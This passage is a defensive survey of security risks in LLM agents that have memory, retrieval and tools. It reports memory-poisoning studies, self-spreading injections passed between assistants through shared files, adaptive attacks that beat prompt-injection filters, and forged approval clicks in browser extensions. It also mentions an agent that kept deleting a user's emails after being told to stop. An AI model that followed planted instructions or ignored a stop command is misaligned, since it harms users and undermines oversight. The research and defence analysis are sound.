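Memory and tools can also create risk together without any data leaving the system. In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with a safe tool and a drastic one. When a server misbehaved, for example, the agent could inspect it or shut it down. The researchers added three false records to the 300 genuine ones in the agent's memory store: a technical fact, an incident report and a policy. None contained instructions for the agent, but all three made the drastic tool look like the sensible choice.

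The researchers tested ten models on three benchmarks, with three scenarios per benchmark and 200 tasks per scenario. Depending on the model and benchmark, agents chose the drastic tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks. For Llama-3-8B on one benchmark, the rate was 78.6% with three different kinds of record and 59.4% when all three records were the same kind. When the attacker planted the records through ordinary conversation instead of writing them directly to the store, the rate was still 71.4%. In a separate test, the attack still succeeded 43.1% of the time after the store grew to 2,000 genuine records with no more false ones added.

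These rates count every choice of the drastic tool, including any that the agent would have made with a clean memory. Those choices are probably a small share of the total, at least for some models. On the benchmark where Llama-3-8B chose the drastic tool 78.6% of the time, a weaker attack through tool descriptions had a rate of only 8.5%. The study measured single choices, not their consequences, and its newest models date from 2025.

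*From Storage to Steering* (2026) found that poisoned memories could steer an agent's choice of tools. The attack still succeeded 94.4% of the time after the researchers removed a line telling the agent to prioritise its memories. Summarising conversations before saving them made false memories less likely to be stored, but did little to weaken those already stored.

A coffee company's assistant, for example, can either open a repair case or issue a refund. Three false notes about a faulty batch of pumps could make it choose refunds, although nobody has changed the refund tool or its description. Without tools, the same notes could only lead it to give bad advice, which a person might question.

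### An attack that came back through retrieval

If someone finds a poisoned note, blocking access to the memory store seems an obvious remedy. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested this on agents that also had document retrieval and a tool for sending email. Each run had four sessions, and the software wiped the conversation history between them:

1. The user asks the agent to find the company's compliance rules and save them. One of the documents is a planted memo telling the agent to forward all outgoing email to an outside address.
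2. The agent does an unrelated task.
3. It does another one.
4. The user asks it to review its stored policies and draft a status email.

Leong then removed tools in the last session only. The table shows how many runs sent email to the attacker:

| Tools in the last session | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| No memory recall | 0 of 95 | 74 of 99 |
| No memory recall or list of notes | 17 of 99 | 45 of 100 |
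| No memory recall or document search | 0 of 173 | 0 of 285 |
| No memory recall, list of notes or document search | 0 of 194 | 0 of 253 |

Without memory recall, GPT-5.1 searched the documents again, found the memo and followed it. Every successful attack in the second and third rows involved such a search. Once Leong removed document search as well, none of the 905 runs leaked anything.

The first row was collected later, under different settings, and a software bug garbled what the agents saved in the other runs. The drop from 100% to 75% is therefore only a rough measure of how much the memory block helped. Comparisons among the other rows are more reliable because those runs come from the same collection.

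Leong first tried the memory block on nine open models that ran locally, and it stopped the attack on eight of them. On three other models, which ran on Amazon's servers, the attack still succeeded in 33 to 98% of runs, so a developer who tested only those eight would have wrongly considered the problem solved. How a developer disables memory also matters. When the recall tool stayed available but returned no results, neither GPT model searched the documents, and none of 295 runs leaked.

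The document collection held only three documents, two of them planted, so a search almost always returned the memo. The tools were also simulated. The experiment therefore shows that the second route exists, but not how often an agent would retrieve the memo from a large collection. For the coffee company, this means deleting the scammer's refund address from memory isn't enough if the address is also in an indexed forum post.

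### Spread between separate assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested whether an attack could spread between assistants with private memories and no way to contact each other. Their users only exchanged files, as colleagues and friends normally do. The attack worked in a cycle:

1. Alice's assistant reads a poisoned report. It saves the attacker's message, along with an instruction to send every new file through an outside service.
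2. Alice later asks for a handover note. The assistant writes the message into it and sends it to the service, which inserts a fresh copy of the whole attack.
3. Alice gives the note to Bob. When Bob's assistant reads it, the cycle starts again.

The researchers simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, half of them at work and half in private life, with one poisoned file in each group. They ran every group twice on each of four models. In the table, step 1 is an assistant that read the original file, step 2 is one that read a file written by the first assistant, and so on:

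| Model | Assistants that saved the message | Runs reaching step 2 | Runs reaching step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended. After accounting for this, the researchers estimated that a chain had a 71% chance of continuing for one more step on GPT-5.6 Luna and a 98% chance on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At those rates, about 25% of chains on Luna (0.71⁴) and 92% on DeepSeek (0.98⁴) would continue for four more steps.

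In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, the attack reached 60 to 80% of assistants running on Luna and at least 90% of those running on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one run, a single file accounted for 22 of the 30 infections over 41 rounds. Clearing one assistant's memory would not stop such an attack, because the next shared file could put the message back.

The cycle needs memory, the ability to read and write files, and access to an outside service. In a test without the service, the assistants had to copy the attack themselves, and 21% saved both the message and the instructions for spreading it, compared with 32 to 73% with the service. This test used a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which may explain some of the difference.

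These attacks also took a lot of work to develop. The researchers tailored the wording to each model and needed 4,002 test jobs to find one that spread on Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, and they didn't try the strongest models. They also cite an OpenAI report that self-copying injections emerged while it was training its models, with no effects outside simulated tools.

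### A worked example with assumed numbers

None of these experiments measures how often a whole application causes harm in normal use. A calculation using only assumed numbers can still show how the capabilities multiply each other's effects.

An application has 10,000 users, and it reads 200 outside items a day for each of them. One item in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and the model follows 1% of those:

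**10,000 × 200 × 1/10,000 × 1% = 2 successful attacks a day**

Suppose each successful attack leaves an entry in memory that affects 50 later sessions. The day's two successful attacks then affect 100 sessions. If 20 people share the memory and each has 50 sessions, the number rises to 2,000. If 5% of those sessions trigger an unwanted action, such as a refund, each day's two attacks eventually cause 100 unwanted actions.

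The same assumptions give very different results when the application has fewer capabilities:

| Application | Sessions affected by one day's attacks | Unwanted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, no memory | 2 | 0.1 |
| Shared memory, no tools | 2,000 | 0 |
| Tools and separate memories | 100 | 5 |
| Tools and shared memory | 2,000 | 100 |

Adding the first two rows gives 0.1 actions for an application with both tools and shared memory. The correct figure under these assumptions is 1,000 times higher, because memory multiplies the number of sessions in which a tool can do something wrong.

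*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 9,676 pages with instructions aimed at AI systems, or about one in 124,000. At that rate, the example would give 8 actions instead of 100. The search looked for known phrases, so it would have missed unusual wording, and a company's incoming email may contain more attacks than the average web page. However, many of the instructions found were meant to disrupt or detect bots, not to steal anything. In the paper's tests, models followed such instructions 0.2 to 1.1% of the time when the page's structure was preserved, and smaller models given plain text followed them up to 8% of the time. The 1% assumed in the example is within that range.

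Now suppose the company adds three controls. Separate memory for each user divides the 100 actions by 20. Deleting entries after 5 sessions instead of 50 divides them by 10. A check that stops 80% of unwanted actions divides them by 5:

**100 ÷ 20 ÷ 10 ÷ 5 = 0.1**

That is one unwanted action for every ten days of attacks.

### When controls fail together

The last calculation assumes that each control works as well on attacks that got past the others as it does on attacks in general. This is often untrue, because several controls may depend on the same information.

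In the coffee company's assistant, all three could rely on a label attached to each note that records its owner, date and source. Suppose a summarising step erases the label from 5% of planted entries. The software treats a note without an owner as shared, a note without a date never expires, and the final check mistakes the note for one the company wrote. For those entries all three controls fail, and the average becomes:

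**95% × 0.1 + 5% × 100 = 5.1 actions**

If each control instead failed on its own random 5% of entries, the average would be about 0.34. The shared fault makes the result 15 times worse, even though each control is equally reliable in both cases. Testing the controls one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

In Leong's experiment, two of the defences failed on the same attack. Both were filters that checked every document the agent retrieved, one using a small classifier and the other a small language model. Both let the planted memo through in all 360 sessions because it read like an ordinary company policy, so using them together would probably have stopped nothing. Three much stronger models recognised the memo in 50 out of 50 trials each, but Leong tested them only on single documents, not as part of an agent.

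Attackers can also make failures cluster. In the example, the model sees 200 planted items a day and follows 1% of them on average. If one attacker wrote all 200 with wording that works 70% of the time, as the most effective framings did in the role-confusion experiment, 140 would succeed that day instead of 2. An average of 0.1 actions could therefore consist of many months with few or no actions and a single day with many.

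### Does risk always grow with capability?

Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) state in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that expanding an agent's capabilities directly increases its attack surface, the ways an attacker can reach or misuse it. They argue this from how agents are built and don't measure it. The claim is nearly true by definition, since a new data source or tool gives an attacker one more thing to try, but it doesn't establish whether actual harm also increases.

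Sometimes a capability reduces harm. Retrieval makes wrong answers much less common when it finds the right document. Useful memories can also protect an agent from false ones. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), GPT-4o-mini accepted only 25% of poisoned entries when the store already contained relevant, correct memories. In one setup with existing memories, a Llama model accepted poisoned entries but never acted on them, while the attack succeeded 53% of the time in the baseline. However, attacks succeeded more often when the agent recalled ten entries at a time instead of three.

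Exposure to something dangerous also often causes no harm. In the tests with shared logins, agents nearly always had another user's login in their context but rarely used it. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) compared agents with poisoned memories to agents with clean ones. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, four earlier memory attacks succeeded in 4.8 to 14.6% of cases. For three of them, the added harm was too small to distinguish from zero.

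Newer models also resist simple attacks well. According to Willison, Anthropic commissioned a test of its programming agent, Claude Code, with three recent models and an automatic check on each action. None of the 720 injection attempts succeeded, but they came from only 72 scenarios, so the test can't rule out a weakness that affects a few percent of them. Willison would like more independent confirmation. He also doubts that such a check could catch a malicious software package that the agent has an ordinary reason to install.

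Resistance doesn't increase steadily with each new model. In Leong's tests, GPT-5 sent email to the attacker in 1 of 10 runs, GPT-5.1 in 10 of 10 and GPT-5.2 in 5 of 10. GPT-5.4 did so in none of 40, but the user had asked only for a draft and GPT-5.4 sent no email at all, so this result doesn't show that it resisted the attack. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send the message, GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also scored zero, did so in 5 and 6 of 20.

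GPT-5.6 Luna's resistance depended on how much effort the attacker made. It never saved the attacker's address in Leong's ten runs with a fixed document, and it was the most resistant of the seven models in the test with split instructions. But *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports wording, found after thousands of attempts, that spread from one Luna assistant to the next in more than half of the paper's runs.

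The claim is therefore strongest for an application facing a persistent attacker, who can look for the one path the new capability opened. It is much weaker for average harm, because a well-chosen document collection could prevent more wrong answers than it causes, especially if outsiders can't write to it.

### How few studies isolate one capability

To find out what a capability adds, researchers need to run the same application with and without it, keeping everything else the same. Few of the studies do this.

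The workplace scenarios in *PiSAs* come close to a controlled comparison, because the agents had the same model and tasks with and without memory. But each agent with memory received both a private store and a shared one, so the results don't separate their effects. Nawal and colleagues made a similar comparison for web retrieval. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) also added retrieval to five models and found that they refused less often. Safety instructions usually reversed only part of this drop. The retrieved text may not be the whole cause, because the agents with retrieval were also instructed to search and summarise, which may have focused them on finishing the task.

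*MemMorph* compares different attacks on agents that all have memory and tools, so it can't show how much each capability contributes to the risk. Leong removed memory recall alone, then memory recall and document search together, but not document search alone.

Reviews find similar gaps. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, examined 66 studies, including 22 attack experiments with public materials, and 11 benchmarks. Most of the evidence concerned single agents, and less of it covered lasting attacks or complex groups of agents. They caution that this describes their selection, not all research. Chu's search, which ended in April 2026, found no benchmark for attacks that continue across sessions. *MemSecBench* and other memory tests have since begun to fill that gap.

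Measuring an interaction between two capabilities takes four versions of the same application: one with neither, one with each, and one with both. For memory and tools, the interaction is:

**harm with both − harm with memory only − harm with tools only + harm with neither**

With the assumed numbers for separate memories, this is 5 − 0 − 0.1 + 0, or 4.9 unwanted actions from each day's attacks. Testing every combination of memory, retrieval, tools and MCP would take 16 versions, which is a lot of work for a research group that also wants to compare models. The coffee company has only one assistant to test, so it could switch off memory and the refund tool in turn, give each version the same planted forum posts and customer requests, and count the wrong refunds.

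## Controls that span the whole application

The coffee company has set expiry dates on its saved notes, added permission checks to its document search, narrowed its refund tool's access and reviewed its outside servers. Each control protects one part of the assistant. Chu argues that a control at one layer can't detect an attack at another. For example, an expiry date on a saved note won't stop a tracking result from triggering a refund within the same minute. The company therefore also needs controls that follow text and decisions from one component to the next.

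### Why filters and instructions are not enough

The easiest option is to tell the model to ignore planted instructions, or to filter everything it reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested new attacks on 12 published defences of this general kind, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaking. In the original tests of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded, but those tests often used fixed lists of known attacks or search programs that took no account of the defence.

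Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, mostly with programs that repeatedly scored and revised the wording. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition. These are some of the automated results for prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay more attention to it | Above 95% |
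| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

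With fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task, so repeating the task doesn't help. An attack on a filter looked like an ordinary company policy about deleting temporary files.

The table doesn't rank the defences because their tests differed. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless attackers.

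Newer defences do better, but their scores also depend on which attacks are tested. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the company's older test succeeded against Claude Opus 5, even without extra safeguards. In a newer test with stronger attacks from professional testers, 3.8% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded. Adding filters for incoming text and a check on each action reduced the success rate to zero for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Claude Fable 5.

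Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, explain why such results can't become a guarantee. If a system decides what counts as an instruction only from the text, an attacker can write text that it will treat as an instruction with some probability above zero. The argument also applies to a second model acting as a guard, because that model reads the same text. The argument doesn't establish how large the probability is, and it may be small for the best current systems. To get a guarantee, developers need a record of the text's source that the text can't change, and ordinary code that uses this record to permit or refuse actions.

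There is still little evidence that enforcement outside the model withstands attacks adapted to it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such defence and found an attack success rate of 4.2% before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards. However, the sample size was only three, and the study left CaMeL, a better-known design, for future work.

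### How information-flow control works

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide what the application may do. The version below uses two labels. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data. When the software combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter label:

- **Trust:** the result is trusted only if x and y are both trusted.
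- **Readers:** readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), which means only people who may read both.

Suppose Nina, an employee of the coffee company, asks its internal LLM assistant to summarise recent emails about a pump recall and send the summary to Omar, Nina's manager. The assistant finds one email from an engineer that contains figures, and another from a stranger with a planted instruction to forward those figures to an outside address.

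| Text | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Nina's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Engineer's email with fault figures | Trusted | Nina, Omar and the engineer |
| Stranger's email | Untrusted | Anyone |
| All three combined | Untrusted | Nina, Omar and the engineer |

The company sets two conditions for sending an email. The decision to send it and the choice of recipient must come from trusted text, and the recipient must be allowed to read the contents. A simple version then works like this:

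1. The software labels each text when it arrives, using the login session and the mail system's records.
2. The model reads all three texts. The software can't tell which of them influenced the model's next output, so it gives that output the combined label.
3. If the model follows the planted instruction and tries to email the outside address, the software refuses. The decision came after the model had read untrusted text, and the recipient isn't on the list of readers.
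4. If the model ignores the instruction and tries to email Omar, the software refuses again. Omar may read the figures, but the model still made the decision after reading untrusted text.

The last step shows the cost of simple labelling. It stops the theft, but Nina doesn't get the summary sent either.

### How FIDES and CaMeL let honest tasks through

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that avoids this problem by hiding text from the model that chooses the actions. When a tool result would make the label on the model's context stricter, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

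In Nina's case, the planning model receives the request and the names of two variables. It calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarise their contents. The summary goes into a third variable with the combined label, and the planning model sends that variable to Omar. Both conditions hold because the planning model's context contains only trusted text and Omar may read the contents. The planted instruction can still make the summary misleading, but it can't determine who receives it.

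When the planning model needs to know what a variable contains, FIDES can have the second model answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The answer may be wrong, but it can't contain an instruction.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the two jobs earlier. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), its planning model writes a Python program setting out the steps and tool calls, while another model processes the untrusted data and can't change those steps. For Nina, the program would search for the emails, summarise them and send the result to Omar. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how the software records each value's origin and checks the rules when the program runs. It also criticises using Python, even in restricted form, because features such as dynamic types make it hard to analyse in advance where information can go.

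Both designs have trouble when the right action depends on untrusted text. If Nina says "do everything on this list" and the list comes from a stranger, the agent has to read it to know what to do. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on a similar task, where the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents determined which tools ran. With CaMeL's rule checks turned off, two attacks succeeded this way.

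### Security, lost tasks and cost

With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. Without the rules, practical attacks succeeded against every design Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES. So hiding text isn't enough, and the company also has to write the rules correctly.

With enforcement on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With enforcement off, its extra steps reduced task success by 6.3% compared with the basic agent.

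Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In the rerun in *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL blocked every attack when its rule checks were on, but task success collapsed. Turning the checks off let 138 of 141 attacks in one group succeed on the model MiMo-v2.5. The results may differ because of the models or the strictness of the rules, so a developer can't assume that the smaller loss in task success will hold for another application.

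*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple prompts and filters, since the programs it writes are typically longer than ordinary tool calls. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss of task success will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

Later work tries to reduce these drawbacks or cover more kinds of agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security and normal task success for a newer design, RANDORI. *Flowsh* (2026) applies information-flow control to a shell, the command line through which an agent runs programs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines several agents working together, where an instruction hidden in a database can pass from one agent to the next. Messages between agents therefore have to carry labels.

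Several systems still failed when an attacker altered data that the user had asked the agent to act on. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a document and an attacker has changed the account number, the payment still matches the user's request. Labels can mark the document as untrusted, but they can't show which account number is right.

The guarantees also depend on what the designers chose to trust. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages and the tool descriptions as trusted. The scam email that a customer pasted into the chat would count as trusted, and so would a poisoned tool description from an MCP server. The coffee company would have to label both as outside text. It also has to save the labels with every note, as MemLineage does.

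The company could benefit from this idea without a complete system like FIDES. Its software could label gift messages, forum posts and tracking results as untrusted, and disable the refund tool for the rest of any conversation in which the model reads any of them. Some honest customers would then have to start a new conversation or wait for an employee.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, offers a simpler limit based on the lethal trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

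- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three properties and can't continue in a new session with a fresh context, Meta calls for supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. The rule is easy to apply during a design review. The coffee company's assistant reads gift messages, looks up customers' orders and issues refunds, so it has all three properties and shouldn't run unsupervised.

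Willison objects that untrusted text can trigger a damaging change even without private data. The rule also doesn't account for the model's own errors. To delete the database, Replit's agent needed only access to a sensitive system and the power to change it. Those are just two of the properties, so the rule would have allowed the agent.

Memory also weakens the limit on each session. An assistant could read a stranger's post on Monday, in a session without access to customer data, and save a note. On Tuesday it could recall that note in a session that can issue refunds. Neither session appears to have all three properties unless the software still treats the note as untrusted. The company should therefore treat any recalled note from an outside source as untrusted input.

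*Agentic AI and Security* (2025) applies a similar idea to programming by splitting the work into three sessions. The first reads the private code and writes a list of research questions. The second searches the web without access to the code and writes up the results. The third uses those results to fix the code. A person reads each file passed from one session to the next, because the web results could contain instructions for the session that edits the code. The person therefore reads two documents instead of hundreds of commands, but could still miss a well-written planted claim.

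### What an approval prompt should show

Both the Rule of Two and many existing products rely on people to approve risky actions, but the information people get limits how well they can decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products ask "Allow this action?" without context, while most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line. Previews of the exact changes are more informative, but products mostly offer them for file edits.

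Users can't always tell what a raw command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script. The user sees only the script's name, but approving the command lets any code in the script run. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in that study. In 80 of them, people had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain enough.

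For a refund, a useful approval prompt would show the customer, the item, the amount, the account that will receive the money, and whether staff can reverse the payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests showing whether a user can undo an action. The prompt should mention any outside text the model read before making the request. The company's software should fill in these details from the tool call and its own records. If the model wrote the explanation, an attacker who controlled the model could make a harmful refund sound routine.

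### How people come to approve by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests they review a whole plan more carefully than a single command.

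The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that compares each action with the user's request, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

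People caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Using both would have blocked 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people who were. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt less often.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who weren't software professionals supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automatic check, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

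The rules worked worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than approving each action and 14.5 points less than the automatic check. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand.

In Yan's study, having people approve each action worked at least as well as the automatic check, whereas in Anthropic's study people did far worse than the classifier. This may be partly because more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unwanted, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to the work of an employee who approves refunds all day.

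Habits also develop over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% became more likely to approve and 35% less likely. The study suggests rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by one person. The coffee company could do the same, and could occasionally insert a harmless test request that an employee should reject. It could also remove prompts for small refunds that its software can check against the warehouse records, so that employees see fewer prompts.

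### How software can forge approval

An approval protects the user only if it comes from the user. In July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw that Manifold Security had found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension can start nine built-in tasks when the user clicks a button on Claude's website. Three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

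Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a person had made the click, so another extension that could run code on the same website could fake one. The attacker could choose only from the nine tasks, a limit Anthropic had added after an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed.

The false click started a task but didn't approve it. By default, Claude still showed an approval box that the user had to click before Claude could read anything. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran without asking for approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with that setting on.

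Manifold reported the flaw on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". Manifold also reported that a setting in a web address could turn off all permission checks when the extension's side panel opened. Anthropic closed that report too, saying that only the extension applied this setting, for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. The Hacker News found both weaknesses still present in the version released on July 7, and Anthropic had published no response to the findings by July 14.

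When Anthropic announced the extension's general availability, it described protection against instructions hidden in web pages but didn't mention false clicks. The extension checks each action against the user's request. This may not help against false clicks, because they make the task the attacker chose look like the user's request.

In a later case, software did forge the approval itself. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes a test by the security firm Forever Security. Dispatch lets people send tasks from their phone to Claude on their computer, but it also accepted tasks from a signed-in session on Claude's website. A script on that site sent Claude a task to install a software package, then clicked "Allow" on each approval prompt, which appeared on the same page. The package then ran code on the computer.

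The researchers reported no real attacks. They said Anthropic had told them it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October, but in early November the help page still said existing users on some plans could keep using it. The problem extends beyond one company. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that researchers used a single extension to hijack AI features in five browser products.

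Checking that a click came from a person would have blocked the false clicks in Claude for Chrome. For serious actions, the approval prompt should also appear where the requesting page can't read or change it, such as in a separate app or on the user's phone. The coffee company's employees could approve large refunds in the payment system, with their own login, instead of in the chat window. The payment system should tie each approval to one exact refund, so nobody can change the amount or recipient afterwards.

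### Logs, tests and off switches

When something goes wrong, the company has to trace it through every component. A single reference number can link the incoming text, any note that came from it, the later conversation that recalled the note, and the refund. The log should also record the labels, the software's decision and the reason for it. For an approval, it should record who approved the action, through which system, and exactly what the prompt displayed. Without a record of the prompt, an investigator can't tell whether the employee was careless or the prompt was misleading.

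Tests have to cross the boundaries between customers, sessions and tools. The company could create two test customers and give each a unique, harmless fact, such as an invented machine number. A tester would save one customer's number, then try over several sessions to retrieve it while logged in as the other. Another test could plant a request for a small refund in a gift message and check the payment records after each of the next five conversations. The tester should check what happened in the systems, because the assistant's account may be wrong. After each change to the model, a tool or a server, the company should repeat both these attacks and ordinary customer requests, so that it doesn't mistake a rise in refusals for better security.

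The company also needs a way to turn off one capability without shutting down the whole assistant. Telling the model to stop isn't reliable. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting emails from the researcher's inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to. A switch that revokes the refund tool's credential works whatever the model does, and staff should know where to find it. The Dispatch help page advises users to learn how to disconnect quickly before they turn the feature on, but The Hacker News noted that the page doesn't explain how.

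Switching off memory should stop reading and writing and pause scheduled tasks. The company also has to test what the assistant does next, since Leong's agents found the same planted memo through document search when they lost access to memory. Some switches can work automatically. Claude Code returns to manual approval if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The coffee company could similarly suspend refunds after several refused requests but let the assistant keep answering questions.

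### How official guidance organises the controls

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. Several entries correspond closely to capabilities, so a developer who adds a capability can use the list to find the matching risks. Memory and context poisoning covers saved notes and retrieved documents, tool misuse covers harmful actions, and supply-chain vulnerabilities include outside MCP servers. Other entries cover the abuse of identities and privileges, and attacks that exploit people's trust in agents.

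The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, divides an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. This helps a company decide who is responsible for a risk, but it doesn't specify what to do when an assistant is given a tool for issuing refunds. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre focuses on prompt injection.

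These documents are more useful for checking for missing risks than for finding a particular bug. Manifold matched its Claude for Chrome finding to two entries on OWASP's separate list for LLM applications, prompt injection and excessive agency, but its proposed fix was a single line of ordinary browser code.

### Minimum controls for each capability

The table applies the controls to the coffee company. An application that handles medical records or large payments would need stricter ones.

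| Capability | New consequence | Minimum control | Test of that control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A false note affects later conversations | Save the source and expiry date with each note, and block sensitive actions that depend on outside notes | Plant a false refund address, open five new sessions, and check that no refund goes to it |
| Shared storage | One customer's data reaches another | Identify the owner from the login, and filter before searching | Save a unique fact as one customer and try to get it as another |
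| Document retrieval | Private text reaches the wrong reader, or a planted text changes answers | Keep a separate public index, check permissions before searching, and control who can add documents | Ask about a marked private document as a customer, and try to add a false one as an outsider |
| Tools | A wrong output spends money or changes records | Give each tool narrow access, and enforce limits in code | Request a refund for another customer's order, for too much money, and twice for the same item |
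| MCP servers | An outsider can change what the model reads or what a tool does | Approve each server and tool description, and limit the token and the arguments | Change a description on a test server and check that the host blocks the tool |
| Human approval | A careless or forged click permits an action | Show the real effects, and collect approval outside the page that made the request | Send a request that staff should reject, and try to approve one with a script |
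| Several capabilities together | Text from one component triggers an action in another | Keep labels on data as it moves, and provide a separate off switch for each capability | Plant an instruction in every input, follow it across sessions, and repeat with each capability switched off |
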